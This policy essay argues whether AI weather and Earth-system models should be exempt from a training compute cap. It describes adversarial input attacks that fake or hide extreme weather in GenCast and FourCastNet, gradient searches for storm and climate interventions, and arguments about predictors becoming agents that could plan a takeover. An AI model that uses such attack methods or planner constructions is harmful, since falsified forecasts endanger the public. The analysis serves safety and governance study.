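The Air Force and Navy also fund research at WindBorne, a company that flies weather balloons and has its own AI model. The research includes work on models that can run aboard ships with patchy connections, according to The Next Web's *WindBorne’s AI beats the government’s weather forecasts*. *WindBorne steers an engine-free balloon into a typhoon's eye* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a potential $49 million deal with the Air Force.

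A poorer military would gain more from AI forecasting, but most of that benefit is already available. It can read public forecasts, and it can run an open model on a single chip if it loses its connection to the outside world. A model trained above 10^24 FLOP would help only to the extent that its forecasts were better than these.

People disagree about whether military forecasting is misuse. Those who oppose anything that makes armed forces more effective will count even a small improvement as harm. Others will answer that good forecasts save crews' lives and help a country defend itself.

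Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States or China might suspect that the other's exempt weather model was meant for military use. The suspicion would often be partly right, since one model can serve both civilian and military forecasters.

### Airborne hazards

Wind carries smoke, radioactive material, and chemical and biological agents, so a wind forecast could help someone plan a deliberate release. Because the harm could be very severe, even a little help would matter. But wind forecasts are already public, and they don't help anyone obtain or make a dangerous agent. Emergency services need the same forecasts to warn people downwind.

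Larger global models therefore seem to add little to the risk of misuse, though this judgment rests on general considerations rather than measurement. It covers only models that forecast ordinary weather. A model trained specifically to predict how dangerous materials spread would deserve its own review, however little compute it used.

### Energy and crop markets

A trader who knows before others that a cold spell is coming can buy natural gas while it is still cheap. Trading firms and investment funds were WindBorne's first commercial customers, according to The Next Web.

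An AI weather model can help a trader a lot, because traders profit from having a better forecast than everyone else. The harm is usually small. Trading on a better forecast is generally legal, and the trader's gain is mostly another trader's loss. When traders buy gas before a cold spell, the price rises early, which can lead suppliers to bring in more gas before the cold arrives. The main harm to the public is that a firm has a reason to keep its best forecasts secret, even when they would help people prepare for a storm.

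A compute cap would also probably have little effect on this, because WindBorne's advantage comes mainly from measurements that nobody else has, and its model takes comparatively little computing power to train.

### Attacks on the models themselves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the use of AI in cyberattacks from attacks on AI systems. The same distinction applies to weather models. Misuse means using an accurate forecast to do harm, while an attack means tampering with a model or its input data so that the forecast misleads other people.

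Exempting weather models from a training compute cap directly affects only the risk that people misuse them, not the risk that people attack them. Training GenCast and FourCastNet took far less than 10^24 FLOP, so attackers could target these models whether or not larger ones were allowed.

The most detailed study of such an attack is by Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. They chose 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centers, with a random time in 2022 for each. In simulation, they then made small changes to GenCast's input two days earlier. The largest changes they allowed had these average effects:

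| Quantity | Increase in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 meters per second |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C |
| Rainfall over 12 hours | 221 millimeters |

Much smaller changes were enough to fake an extreme event. A statistical test detected these changes at most about 3% of the time, even though it assumed perfect knowledge of the normal noise in the data. Imgrund and colleagues also altered forecasts to hide real disasters. They removed the rain from Cyclone Amphan in 2020, erased the 2006 European heat wave and moved Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans.

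The experiments limited the added noise to at most 0.25% of the usual uncertainty in the input, but the noise could be spread over the whole globe. The abstract's claim that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements is therefore misleading, and the comparison with tampering with a single satellite is an estimate.

A real attack would be harder than the experiment. Imgrund and colleagues changed the finished analysis, whereas a real attacker would have to corrupt observations before a weather center checked them and combined them with other data. The attacker would also have to keep doing this as new forecasts came out. The method requires the model's weights (its trained parameters). Without them, an attacker who needed 1,000 trials and could make one every 12 hours would take about 500 days. Imgrund and colleagues think such an attack is probably beyond ordinary criminals but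 not beyond a state.

Other models have similar weaknesses. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) made FourCastNet's one-day temperature forecast resemble a target they had chosen, which was the conditions expected at five days. They also altered forecasts over South America alone. Their published results are mostly individual examples, and their method, too, assumes full knowledge of the model.

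*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) studies smaller regional models, using data for 1,320 locations in North America. It suggests that an attacker could profit from a false forecast of heavy rain in a major farming region, which could affect crop prices by leading farmers to delay planting. Such an attack would do more harm than trading on an accurate forecast, because farmers would act on false information.

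Cruder tampering seems to do much less damage. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026) simulated station owners who faked readings to earn larger payments. The fake readings had a negligible average effect on forecasts from two versions of FourCastNet, although in rare cases five cooperating cheaters raised the older version's error by up to 38%. The cheaters weren't trying to corrupt the forecast, so the study is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

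Weather centers can check an AI forecast against a physics-based one. This helps them catch a storm that an attacker has invented, but if they check only when the AI predicts something extreme, they will miss a storm that an attacker has hidden. Disagreement between the forecasts also doesn't prove tampering, since the AI is sometimes right before the physics-based model is. Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying large-scale use of AI models unless the data could be fully trusted. ECMWF and NOAA put AI ensembles into operation later the same year.

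An exemption could still affect these risks indirectly. If much better models led weather services to abandon physics-based forecasts, a successful attack would do more damage. But developers can make a model more robust by including manipulated inputs in its training, and this takes so much extra compute that Imgrund and colleagues think it may be prohibitively expensive. A cap could therefore make this defense harder to use.

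### Deliberate weather modification

A person might also use a weather model to look for ways to change the weather. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to search for physically plausible changes in the atmosphere that would alter the forecast rainfall. The study makes these changes only in a model. Unlike faked inputs, they would have to be made in the real atmosphere to affect the weather, which is much harder than finding them.

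Controlling the weather by brute force would take too much energy. When water vapor condenses into rain, it releases about 2.5 million joules of heat per kilogram. One centimeter of rain over an area 100 km by 100 km weighs 10^11 kilograms, so its condensation releases about 2.5 × 10^17 joules. A one-gigawatt power station would take about eight years to produce that much. Cloud seeding, the best-known method of weather modification, avoids this problem by adding particles to existing clouds, but it cannot create a storm out of dry air.

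To steer a large storm, someone would need to find a small push that grows over several days. Errors in measurements of the atmosphere grow over the same period, so it is hard to predict the push's effect. The model may also be wrong about which pushes work. In attacks on GenCast, tiny changes to the input changed the forecast temperatures by more than 20 °C in two days, and the real atmosphere would almost certainly not respond that way. A search for ways to steer the weather could easily find model errors like these instead of pushes that would work.

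A larger and more accurate model might make fewer such errors, so there is some uplift. But nobody has shown that they can redirect a hurricane or cause a drought on demand, and a better forecast does not supply the aircraft, materials or energy to do so. Using models to search for climate interventions matters more for the question of planning than for present-day misuse.

International law already covers hostile weather modification. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (1977), known as ENMOD, bans military or other hostile use of environmental modification against another party if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Any one of the three is enough. The negotiators recorded what they meant by each:

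- "Widespread" means on the scale of several hundred square kilometers.
- "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets.

The states that negotiated the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention listed changes in clouds, rainfall and cyclones as examples of what environmental modification could cause. They also agreed that hostile use of these phenomena could reasonably be expected to meet the treaty's threshold of "widespread, long-lasting or severe" harm, which makes it difficult for a state to argue that a storm it caused was too small to count.

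The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) bans the hostile use of environmental modification techniques, but not research on them. It permits peaceful weather modification and encourages countries to share scientific information about it, so it gives no reason to forbid a weather model. It also does not seem to apply to faked forecasts, because tampering with data does not manipulate a natural process.

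Enforcement is weak because a party that suspects a violation must take its complaint to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, the treaty has 78 parties and only two review conferences have been held, in 1984 and 1992. Some states tried to remove the threshold for effects but could not get consensus. When the Secretary-General later asked about a third conference, fewer than ten parties supported it. For now, the difficulty of steering the weather probably offers more protection than the treaty does.

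### Where the public baseline could fail

The argument that weather models add little to the risk of misuse depends on good forecasts being publicly available. Such forecasts have often been shared across political divides. In 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that ECMWF had put forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather on its website, so anyone could see a Chinese company's forecasts through a European public agency.

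Private models could become more accurate than public ones, however. WindBorne's model reportedly beats government forecasts already, and an exempt company might train a very large model on its own observations and sell the forecasts to a few clients. Those clients would then gain a bigger advantage than a comparison with today's public models suggests. A government could reduce that advantage by requiring exempt developers to publish their forecasts.

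In a war, countries might also stop sharing observations, or forecasting centers might stop publishing analyses. Open models would still run, but they would start from less accurate estimates of current weather, which would give a larger advantage to a military with its own satellites and balloons. That advantage would come mainly from data, so a training cap would not remove it.

The third weakness is reliance on a few suppliers. NOAA built its operational AI model by fine-tuning GraphCast on its own analyses, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Fine-tuned copies could inherit any hidden flaw in the original model. The Next Web's *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme storms close in* describes three Chinese alternatives: Fengwu from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fuxi from Fudan University and Huawei's Pangu. But models from competing suppliers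 can still share errors inherited from ERA5. Models trained above 10^24 FLOP might also come from only a few laboratories, which would increase the reliance.

### Open release

Developers have published the weights of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and Aurora. The case for treating this as safe is that a new model adds little risk if comparable ones are already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to open AI models in general and recommends lighter measures for releases well below the frontier. Open weights also have benefits that published forecasts can't replace. NOAA could adapt GraphCast to its own data because it had the weights, and a poor country can run an open model without depending on a foreign supplier.

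The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them afterward. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also warns that if developers always compare a new model with existing ones, total risk can grow in small steps. If each release raised a risk by 5%, twenty releases would multiply it by about 2.7, although no single step looked important. Developers can avoid this by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the forecasts available before AI.

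The warning applies less to weather models than to chatbots, because even a perfect forecast would only tell people what the weather will be. The stronger objection to open weights is that attackers can use them to work out how to falsify a forecast. A developer could avoid helping them by publishing forecasts and keeping the weights private, but outside researchers would then find it harder to discover and fix the weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

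Current evidence supports the third premise well for models that only forecast the weather. A larger model seems to help little with the uses that could have the most severe consequences. It most clearly helps traders, whose use of it does limited harm. People who oppose military use or open release can still object to particular models. But both objections apply equally to models below the cap, so a regulator could exempt a training run and decide separately who may have the weights.

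## Whether a large model of the Earth could become a general planner

The fourth premise of the argument for an exemption is that training a large model of the atmosphere, or of the whole Earth, neither produces a system that can pursue arbitrary goals nor brings one much closer. This is plainly true of today's weather models, but it might not hold for those developers could build if they were free to make them as large and broad as they liked.

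### The worry as an argument

The worry runs as follows:

1. With enough compute and broad enough data, a weather model becomes a general model of how the world works.
2. A general model of the world, combined with a search over possible actions, is a planner.
3. The search is easy to add, so the model is the hard part.

Therefore an exemption for weather models would let developers build the hardest part of a dangerous system legally.

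People who study AI in general have made much of this argument, though some of them mean it as good news. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) presents world models, which are learned models of how an environment behaves, as a route to agents that can handle many tasks in many places. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a user could turn a purely predictive system into an agent, on purpose or by accident. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety research but focuses on how errors and attacks lead to unsafe decisions, as when a robot loses track of an obstacle. Published versions of the argument about weather models are hard to find, so the version above is an adaptation.

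*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the third step. It proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which someone could extract by studying the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

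The theorem doesn't work in reverse, however, because a model of the world can exist without an agent that uses it to act. The model inside a general agent also predicts the results of the agent's actions, which a weather forecast does not do.

### What a planner needs besides a forecast

A forecasting model computes the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, u(n+1) = F(u(n)). A planner needs a model G that also takes an action, a(n), as input:

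u(n+1) = G(u(n), a(n)).

It also needs a goal, which is a score R(u) that says how good each state is, and a search that finds the actions a(0), …, a(H−1) with the highest expected total score over H steps:

maximize E[R(u(1)) + … + R(u(H))].

Usually the system carries out only the first action, observes what happened and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Frequent replanning keeps the model's errors from piling up.

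The search can be hard. With five possible actions a day for 14 days, there are 5^14, or about 6 billion, possible plans. Practical planners can't try them all, so they need shortcuts.

The difference between F and G matters most when the training data come from a world in which people were already acting. F then learns an average over whatever they usually did:

p(next state | present state) = Σ p(action | present state) × p(next state | present state, action),

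where the sum runs over all possible actions. Zhu points out that this limits the use of such models for planning and control.

Suppose a model learns from records of the river level below a dam. The dam's operators have always released water before a big storm, so the town downstream has rarely flooded. When the next storm approaches, the model correctly predicts that the town will stay dry. But the operators can't use the model to find out what would happen if they released nothing. It has no input for their decision, so it would still predict a dry town.

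Researchers disagree about whether something like F counts as a world model. Wang and colleagues restrict the term to models that predict the consequences of actions, which excludes GraphCast, while Zhu's definition is broad enough to include it. For safety, what matters is how much work it takes to turn F into a planner, whichever definition is used.

In robotics, it can take surprisingly little to turn a predictor into a planner. Recordings that include the robot's commands are scarce, so developers can train the predictor on ordinary video, which is plentiful, and then train a small inverse model to estimate which action led from one state to the next. The predictor generates a desirable future, and the inverse model estimates the commands that would bring it about.

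Zhu warns that an imagined future may be impossible for the robot to reach, and that several actions may lead to similar results. The first problem is overwhelming for weather, because GraphCast can predict a change from clear skies to a cyclone, but no command a person could give would cause it. Weather records also contain hardly any labeled human actions from which an inverse model could learn.

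### A reservoir operator

Deciding how much water to release from a dam is a planning problem that depends on weather forecasts. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) sets it up in the standard way, with the water level as the state, the amount released as the action, and keeping the level within a desired range as the goal. Tomorrow's level is today's level plus inflow and rain, minus evaporation, overflow and the release.

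A small example shows where each part of the planner is. A reservoir holds 80 units of water and has room for 100. An ensemble forecast gives a 70% chance that a storm will bring 10 units of inflow and a 30% chance that it will bring 50. The operator can release 0, 10 or 30 units beforehand and wants the reservoir to end up full without overflowing. Let the cost be

units short of full + w × units over the top,

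where the weight w says how much worse a unit of flooding is than a unit of lost water.

| Release | Result if inflow is 10 | Result if inflow is 50 | Expected cost if w = 10 | Expected cost if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 short | 30 over | 97 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 short | 20 over | 74 | 20 |
| 30 | 40 short | Exactly full | 28 | 28 |

If a flood would hit a town, w might be 10 and the operator should release 30 units. If it would reach only empty fields, w might be 1 and the operator should release nothing. The forecast is the same in both cases and supplies two inflows and their probabilities. The goal is in the cost formula, the search is a comparison of three rows, and the model of the action's effect is a single subtraction.

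The example also shows that a weather model can be part of a planner without modification, by predicting something the planner can't influence. Releasing water doesn't change the rain, so the operator can run the forecast once and use it to compare every possible release. This weakens one defense of weather models, that they can't help a planner because they have no input for actions.

Real dams work much like this. The Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E) at the University of California San Diego helps reservoir operators use forecasts. Its *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes a study of Lake Oroville in California that fed the same kind of forecasts, up to 14 days ahead, into three rules for releasing water. One of them, model predictive control, recalculated the best releases every day.

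Model predictive control did well with the original forecasts, but its results varied more than those of the other rules across 100 artificial forecasts with similar errors. The weight given to avoiding flood risk often affected the outcome more than the choice of rule did. As in the small example, much of the outcome depends on the goal, which people set.

Nearby, at Lake Mendocino, the old rules forced operators to empty part of the reservoir for the next storm regardless of the forecast. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that a revised manual now lets the US Army Corps of Engineers, at its discretion, store an extra 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic meters) when forecasts and other tools indicate that this is safe. According to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*,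 using forecasts had saved about 54,500 acre-feet at the lake by March 2026. So planners that rely on weather models already exist and do some good, and they are clearly not general intelligences.

### How far breadth carries over

The worry starts with the idea that a weather model becomes general as it grows. Language models are the obvious precedent, since they are trained only to predict the next word but learn to do many other things. Zhu's explanation is that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a model that predicts text learns something about both. The ERA5 weather record has no such descriptions. A larger model can extract more from the record, but it can't learn about subjects the record doesn't cover, such as contract law.

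A model can predict some effects of human activity on the air without understanding people, though one could argue that a good enough predictor would have to understand them. Aurora's pollution forecasts come closest to supporting that argument, because Bodnar and colleagues gave the model no current data on emissions and it had to learn the effects of factories and traffic from past pollution. But a model can lower its error on rush-hour pollution by learning only that pollution rises at about eight in the morning, without understanding why people go to work.

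Aurora has also been useful for predicting variables that its pretraining left out. In *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025), researchers at ETH Zurich kept the main network fixed and trained small decoders to predict hydrological variables from its internal representations. The decoders were more accurate for variables that correlated closely with those Aurora was pretrained on. By the same logic, Aurora might help predict electricity demand, which depends on temperature, but it would be of little help in predicting election results.

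Physics foundation models are a harder test, because their developers train them on many unrelated systems at once. The General Physics Transformer, introduced in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025), learned from 1.8 terabytes of simulations. It can simulate shock waves, heat convection and flows around solid objects without being told which equations apply, because it infers the rules from the preceding frames. Another model, Walrus, learned from an even odder mixture that includes supernovae, sound waves and biological systems. *Physics Steering* (2025) compared Walrus's internal activity in contrasting physical regimes and found evidence that the features which distinguish them carry over to unrelated systems, which at least hints that the model has learned abstract physical concepts.

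The most impressive transfer so far involves a heavy fluid placed on top of a light one. The heavy fluid sinks in fingers, and the two mix chaotically. *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) tested Walrus on this problem. Walrus's developers had deliberately left the problem out of its pretraining, and at first the model failed completely. After fine-tuning on three or fewer simulations, it reproduced the mixing well.

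Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then took a version of Walrus fine-tuned only on simulations and gave it the opening frames of real laboratory experiments. In most experiments over the past few decades, the mixing layer has grown about three times as fast as in idealized simulations, with a growth coefficient near 0.07 instead of 0.02. Walrus's forecasts moved to the laboratory value, though it had never trained on an experiment. It also correctly predicted that mixing would slow in a fluid with stable layers, a situation its fine-tuning data did not include.

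Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, reached a much less flattering conclusion. They tested five designs, including the General Physics Transformer, on eight kinds of physical system and 25 combinations of time scale and starting complexity. These were the main results:

- When the system changed faster or more slowly between frames than in training, errors rose to as much as seven or eight times their usual level.
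- In 37.5% of the pairings of a design with a physical system, a pretrained model did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch.
- In a quarter of the comparisons, a larger pretrained model did worse than the smallest one.
- More complex training data lowered the errors in familiar conditions but made the relative loss in unfamiliar ones bigger.

Chu and colleagues call the models "conditional rather than universal generalists" and doubt that scale alone will fix the problem, but their evidence can't rule out that a far larger model would do better. The two studies are fairly consistent, since Walrus failed on the new problem until it was given a few examples.

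Even the optimistic results concern transfer from one physical system to another. Every system in these studies consists of quantities that vary over space and change according to fixed laws. A model that handled all of them perfectly would be very useful to physicists, and engineers could use it to design things, possibly including weapons. But its training would have taught it nothing about persuading a bank clerk or hiding from an inspector. The first step of the worry therefore fails if "broader" means more physics, though it could hold if developers add data about people.

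### Searching for interventions

Even a narrow model can plan within its field if a user can enter actions. For a weather model, the simplest trick is to treat the action as a change to the input:

G(u, a) = F(u + Ba),

where B converts the action into changes in the variables the model reads. If the action is cooling part of the ocean, for instance, Ba lowers the sea surface temperature there. This costs nothing in training. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute, so one chip could try a thousand changes in less than 17 hours, and a cap on training compute would not count any of it.

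There is a faster way than trial and error. Software for neural networks can calculate how a small change in each input would alter the output, which tells a search which way to go. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) did this with the weather model FuXi to find the small disturbances that most change a cyclone forecast:

1. The computer adds a random disturbance to the starting state.
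2. FuXi makes one forecast with the disturbance and one without it.
3. The software traces the difference back to the starting state and calculates how to change the disturbance to make the difference bigger.
4. The computer adjusts the disturbance, discards details smaller than about 200 km and repeats the process.

The study was about predicting cyclones, not controlling them. But replacing the goal "change the forecast as much as possible" with "move the storm north" would turn the same method into a search for interventions. Physics-based models usually need a separate program, called an adjoint model, to do the third step. AI models don't need one, so they do make planning easier in this respect.

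The fullest example concerns the climate. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the ocean by 4 °C in a simulated world and looked for a pattern of cooling that would restore the original temperatures on land. The cooling came in five bands around the globe, and the search chose the strength of each:

1. The computer runs the model for eight days and calculates how each band affects the remaining error.
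2. It adjusts the five strengths and runs the same eight days again, 15 times in all.
3. It keeps the result, moves on to the next eight days and starts over.

Over two years, this removed about 92% of the warming on land. Planning in short segments was necessary because the atmosphere is chaotic. The calculated effects were reliable for up to 14 days and useless by about 28.

The result depended heavily on the goal. When Dubey and colleagues asked only for the right average temperature on land, the search put the strongest cooling at the equator and dried out the tropics. When they used the same model but asked for the right temperature everywhere on land, rainfall recovered too, although it was not part of the goal. People who worry about planners often fear outcomes like the first, in which a system achieves a badly chosen goal and wrecks something the goal left out.

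Most of the work used a physics-based model, but Dubey and colleagues also tested the plan in NeuralGCM and in LUCIE, an AI model trained on ERA5. In both, it worked better than cooling every band by 4 °C. When they searched for a new plan using each model, the NeuralGCM plan agreed with the physics-based one, while the LUCIE plan put the strongest cooling in the subtropics. Purely learned models are known to make errors in climates far from their training data, so the LUCIE result may be wrong.

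Like a search for ways to steer a storm, this search may exploit such errors. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting plans "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Changing the input may also cause errors because, in the historical record, a warm patch of ocean comes with the winds and clouds that produced it. A model that has learned this association may be wrong about an ocean that somebody has warmed or cooled artificially.

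Some actions can't be entered into the model until developers retrain it. One proposal for cooling the Earth is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) explains that when the developers of a large climate dataset included simulations of this, the four usual inputs did not represent the particles, so they had to add one for how much sunlight the particles block. A regulator could look for such inputs, since they show that someone intends the model to answer questions about the effects of actions people might take.

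Other searches produce plans without a means of carrying them out. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) found that removing some water vapor near the sea surface, about 250 km from the center of a simulated cyclone, would weaken the cyclone. They do not say how anyone would remove it. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) likewise treats changes in temperature and humidity as available actions without assuming any way to make them.

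Dubey and colleagues describe their work as an idealized demonstration. They imposed the cooling directly on the sea surface and left out how the ocean would respond and how anyone would deliver the cooling. So learned models of the Earth can already support planning about the Earth, though mostly in theory. The plans cover only a few physical interventions, and a person has to choose the goal and write the search each time.

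### Language models that call weather models

The second step of the worry requires a system that can supply goals and choose actions in general, and the systems that do this today are language models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an agent as a policy that decides what to do, a set of possible actions, tools, memory and a final step that produces the forecast. In one common arrangement, a language model controls the agent and calls specialized forecasting models as needed, and GraphCast would be one of those tools.

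Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Zephyrus*, built an agent like this for weather science. A user asks a question in plain English. The language model writes a short program, which can look up past weather, find places on a map, run an AI forecast or start a climate simulation. A server runs the program and returns the result. The language model then either answers or writes more code, for up to 20 rounds.

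On a test of 2,230 questions, the agents' accuracy was up to 44 percentage points higher than that of language models without the tools. The hardest questions were still difficult for the leading language models of 2025, though newer ones may do better. Some of these were about what would have happened under different conditions, the kind of question a planner has to answer.

Zephyrus's general ability comes from its language model, which the exemption would not cover. A better weather model would make the agent's answers about the weather more accurate, but would not make it better at writing code or deciding what to try next. A better language model would improve all three, and would also make the agent more useful for tasks unrelated to weather.

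The weather model could still contribute something. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people could keep using language models that existed before the agreement and connect them to any weather model. An agent timing a cyberattack for the worst day of a heat wave would benefit from a good forecast, but it could get one from a public website. It is also hard to think of a plan for taking over the world that depends on a better seven-day forecast.

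### Scientist AI and the pull toward agents

Some researchers think purely predictive models are the solution to dangerous AI. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. One part, the world model, would generate theories that fit the evidence. The other, the inference machine, would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question.

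Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals of its own and affordances (ways to act on the world) to be dangerous. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people could lose control of an AI. A Scientist AI would have no goals and could only report probabilities.

A weather model passes this test more easily than a Scientist AI would, so anyone who finds the proposal for a Scientist AI reassuring should find GraphCast very reassuring. A weather model has no goals, because it is trained only to match what happened. It outputs maps and covers a single subject, whereas a Scientist AI is supposed to answer questions about everything.

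Bengio and colleagues also claim that a Scientist AI would get safer with more compute, because its training has one correct solution and more compute brings it closer to that solution. Similarly, the best possible weather forecast under squared error is the true average of the possible outcomes, and using a larger network doesn't change that. If this is right, a compute cap makes little sense for models of this kind. But Bengio and colleagues made their prediction about Scientist AI when nobody had built one.

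The same paper contains the best objection. A user could repeatedly give a Scientist AI new observations, ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have another program carry out the answers. The combination would behave like an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the Scientist AI estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm and withhold the risky ones, but they concede that technical measures alone would not be enough.

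This objection applies to systems that can understand a request for a plan. A language model or a Scientist AI already represents agents, goals and plans, so a user can get a plan by asking for one. GraphCast can't take such a request because its only input is weather data. The user would have to build most of the planner themselves by listing the possible actions, describing what each does, defining the goal and writing the search.

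According to an older argument, tools tend to become agents even if nobody intends it. A tool that gives advice needs a person to read the advice and act on it, which is slow and expensive. A company that lets the system act by itself will outcompete one that doesn't, so companies gradually remove the human operators from useful tools. On this view, a promise that a model will remain only a predictor is unreliable, because the incentive to break it grows with the model's accuracy.

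Robotics supports the argument. Developers have turned video predictors into robot controllers, and Zhu describes recent systems that learn to predict and act at the same time. One of them, Fast-WAM, can skip the prediction when it acts and still does about as well as systems that predict first.

The example of dams supports this claim less. Forecasts have guided releases at Lake Mendocino since 2017, but the Army Corps still makes the decisions. This may be because public agencies are slow, or because people want a person to be accountable if there is a flood. Even if the Corps automated the dam completely, the result would be a narrow agent that opens and closes gates. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, might be safe to operate because their knowledge and abilities are so limited, although they warn that several such agents could collude.

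So the older argument is probably right that developers will build agents around weather models, but it gives no reason to think those agents will be general. For an agent to be general, the model itself would have to cover much more of the world.

### From GraphCast to a model of society

Bodnar and colleagues hope that foundation models will eventually cover the whole Earth. A digital twin is a model kept synchronized with a particular real thing, such as a jet engine or a city. Europe's Destination Earth project aims to build a digital twin of the Earth, and *A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (2025) mentions a chatbot that ECMWF created to give people access to the project's weather and climate data. Published models that combine the weather with power grids, shipping and human behavior are hard to find, so the last three cases below are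 hypothetical.

| Model | What it covers | Human actions that a user can enter |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Weather | None, except as changes to the starting state |
| Aurora | Weather, ocean waves, air pollution | None, though pollution data contain traces of human activity |
| Walrus | Many unrelated physical systems | None, except as changes to the starting state |
| Climate model with an aerosol input | Climate | The amount of reflective particles |
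| Twin with dams, crops and power grids | Weather and the physical systems that depend on it | Water releases, planting, switching power lines |
| Twin that adds shipping and human behavior | How people and companies respond to events | Orders, prices, announcements, threats |
| The same twin with a goal, a search and access to real controls | The same | The system chooses and carries out the actions |

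In the first three cases, the models get broader, but a planner built on any of them could still only look for changes in physical conditions. An aerosol input matters to governments because a country could use the model to design a climate that suits it but harms a neighbor. That is a serious political problem, but it involves only one input that the planner can control, and a general planner would need thousands.

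The worry becomes more serious when the twin includes the power grid. A utility would use it to find which lines to switch off in an ice storm to keep most of the city supplied. A search with the opposite goal would find the lines whose loss would do the most damage. Neither use needs general intelligence, and accurate weather predictions would make both more effective. The danger is mainly misuse, so the case for treating weather models as harmless no longer applies to such a twin, even if a runaway planner still seems unlikely.

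Adding human behavior to the model is the step that matters most for loss of control. An AI planning to take power from people would have to predict how they would respond. GraphCast contains none of the knowledge this requires, but a model that predicts how shippers react to a closed port, how voters react to a shortage and how officials react to a threat contains much of it.

Forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of the wind, can also change what they predict. If a model predicts a bread shortage, people may buy all the bread and cause one. A developer who kept training the model on the outcomes of its own published forecasts could end up rewarding it for predictions that make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues worry about this in the case of elections. They propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence.

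Such a twin may not be much of a planner. Records of shipping and electricity use show what people did under the rules and prices of the time. A model trained on them learns the average of people's usual choices, like the model of the river below the dam, and its predictions may fail as soon as someone does something unusual. Economists have known this problem for decades as the Lucas critique. The twin's developers would need records of many deliberate changes and their effects, and those are scarce.

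If developers did succeed, a compute cap might still not stop the last step. Suppose an exemption let them train the twin with 10^25 FLOP. They could then fine-tune it on records of actions with 10^22 FLOP, well within the 10^23 that MIRI's draft allows for post-training, and the search would not count as training. The exemption would have covered almost all of the regulated compute. For a model this broad, the third step of the worry is correct, and an authority would have to ask about data and inputs before training began. Whether a weather exemption should cover such a model is a question about the exemption's boundary.

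The fourth premise is therefore well supported for models of the atmosphere and other physical models of the Earth. It becomes doubtful once a model has inputs for many human decisions, and it fails for a model that can predict how people will respond to those decisions. Whether the premise holds depends little on training compute. A weather model trained with 10^25 FLOP on satellite images would be further from a general planner than a much smaller model trained on everyone's email.

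## Where the boundary of a weather exemption would run

The fifth premise of the argument for an exemption is that a rule can separate weather and climate models from other models by features an inspector can check. European regulators have already made this kind of distinction, though for a different purpose.

### The European weather example

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it unfeasible to list those tasks, so they use a simpler criterion of 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text.

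The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives it as wide a range of abilities. The criterion also includes image and video generators because, although they can do less, users can ask them for almost any picture. The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

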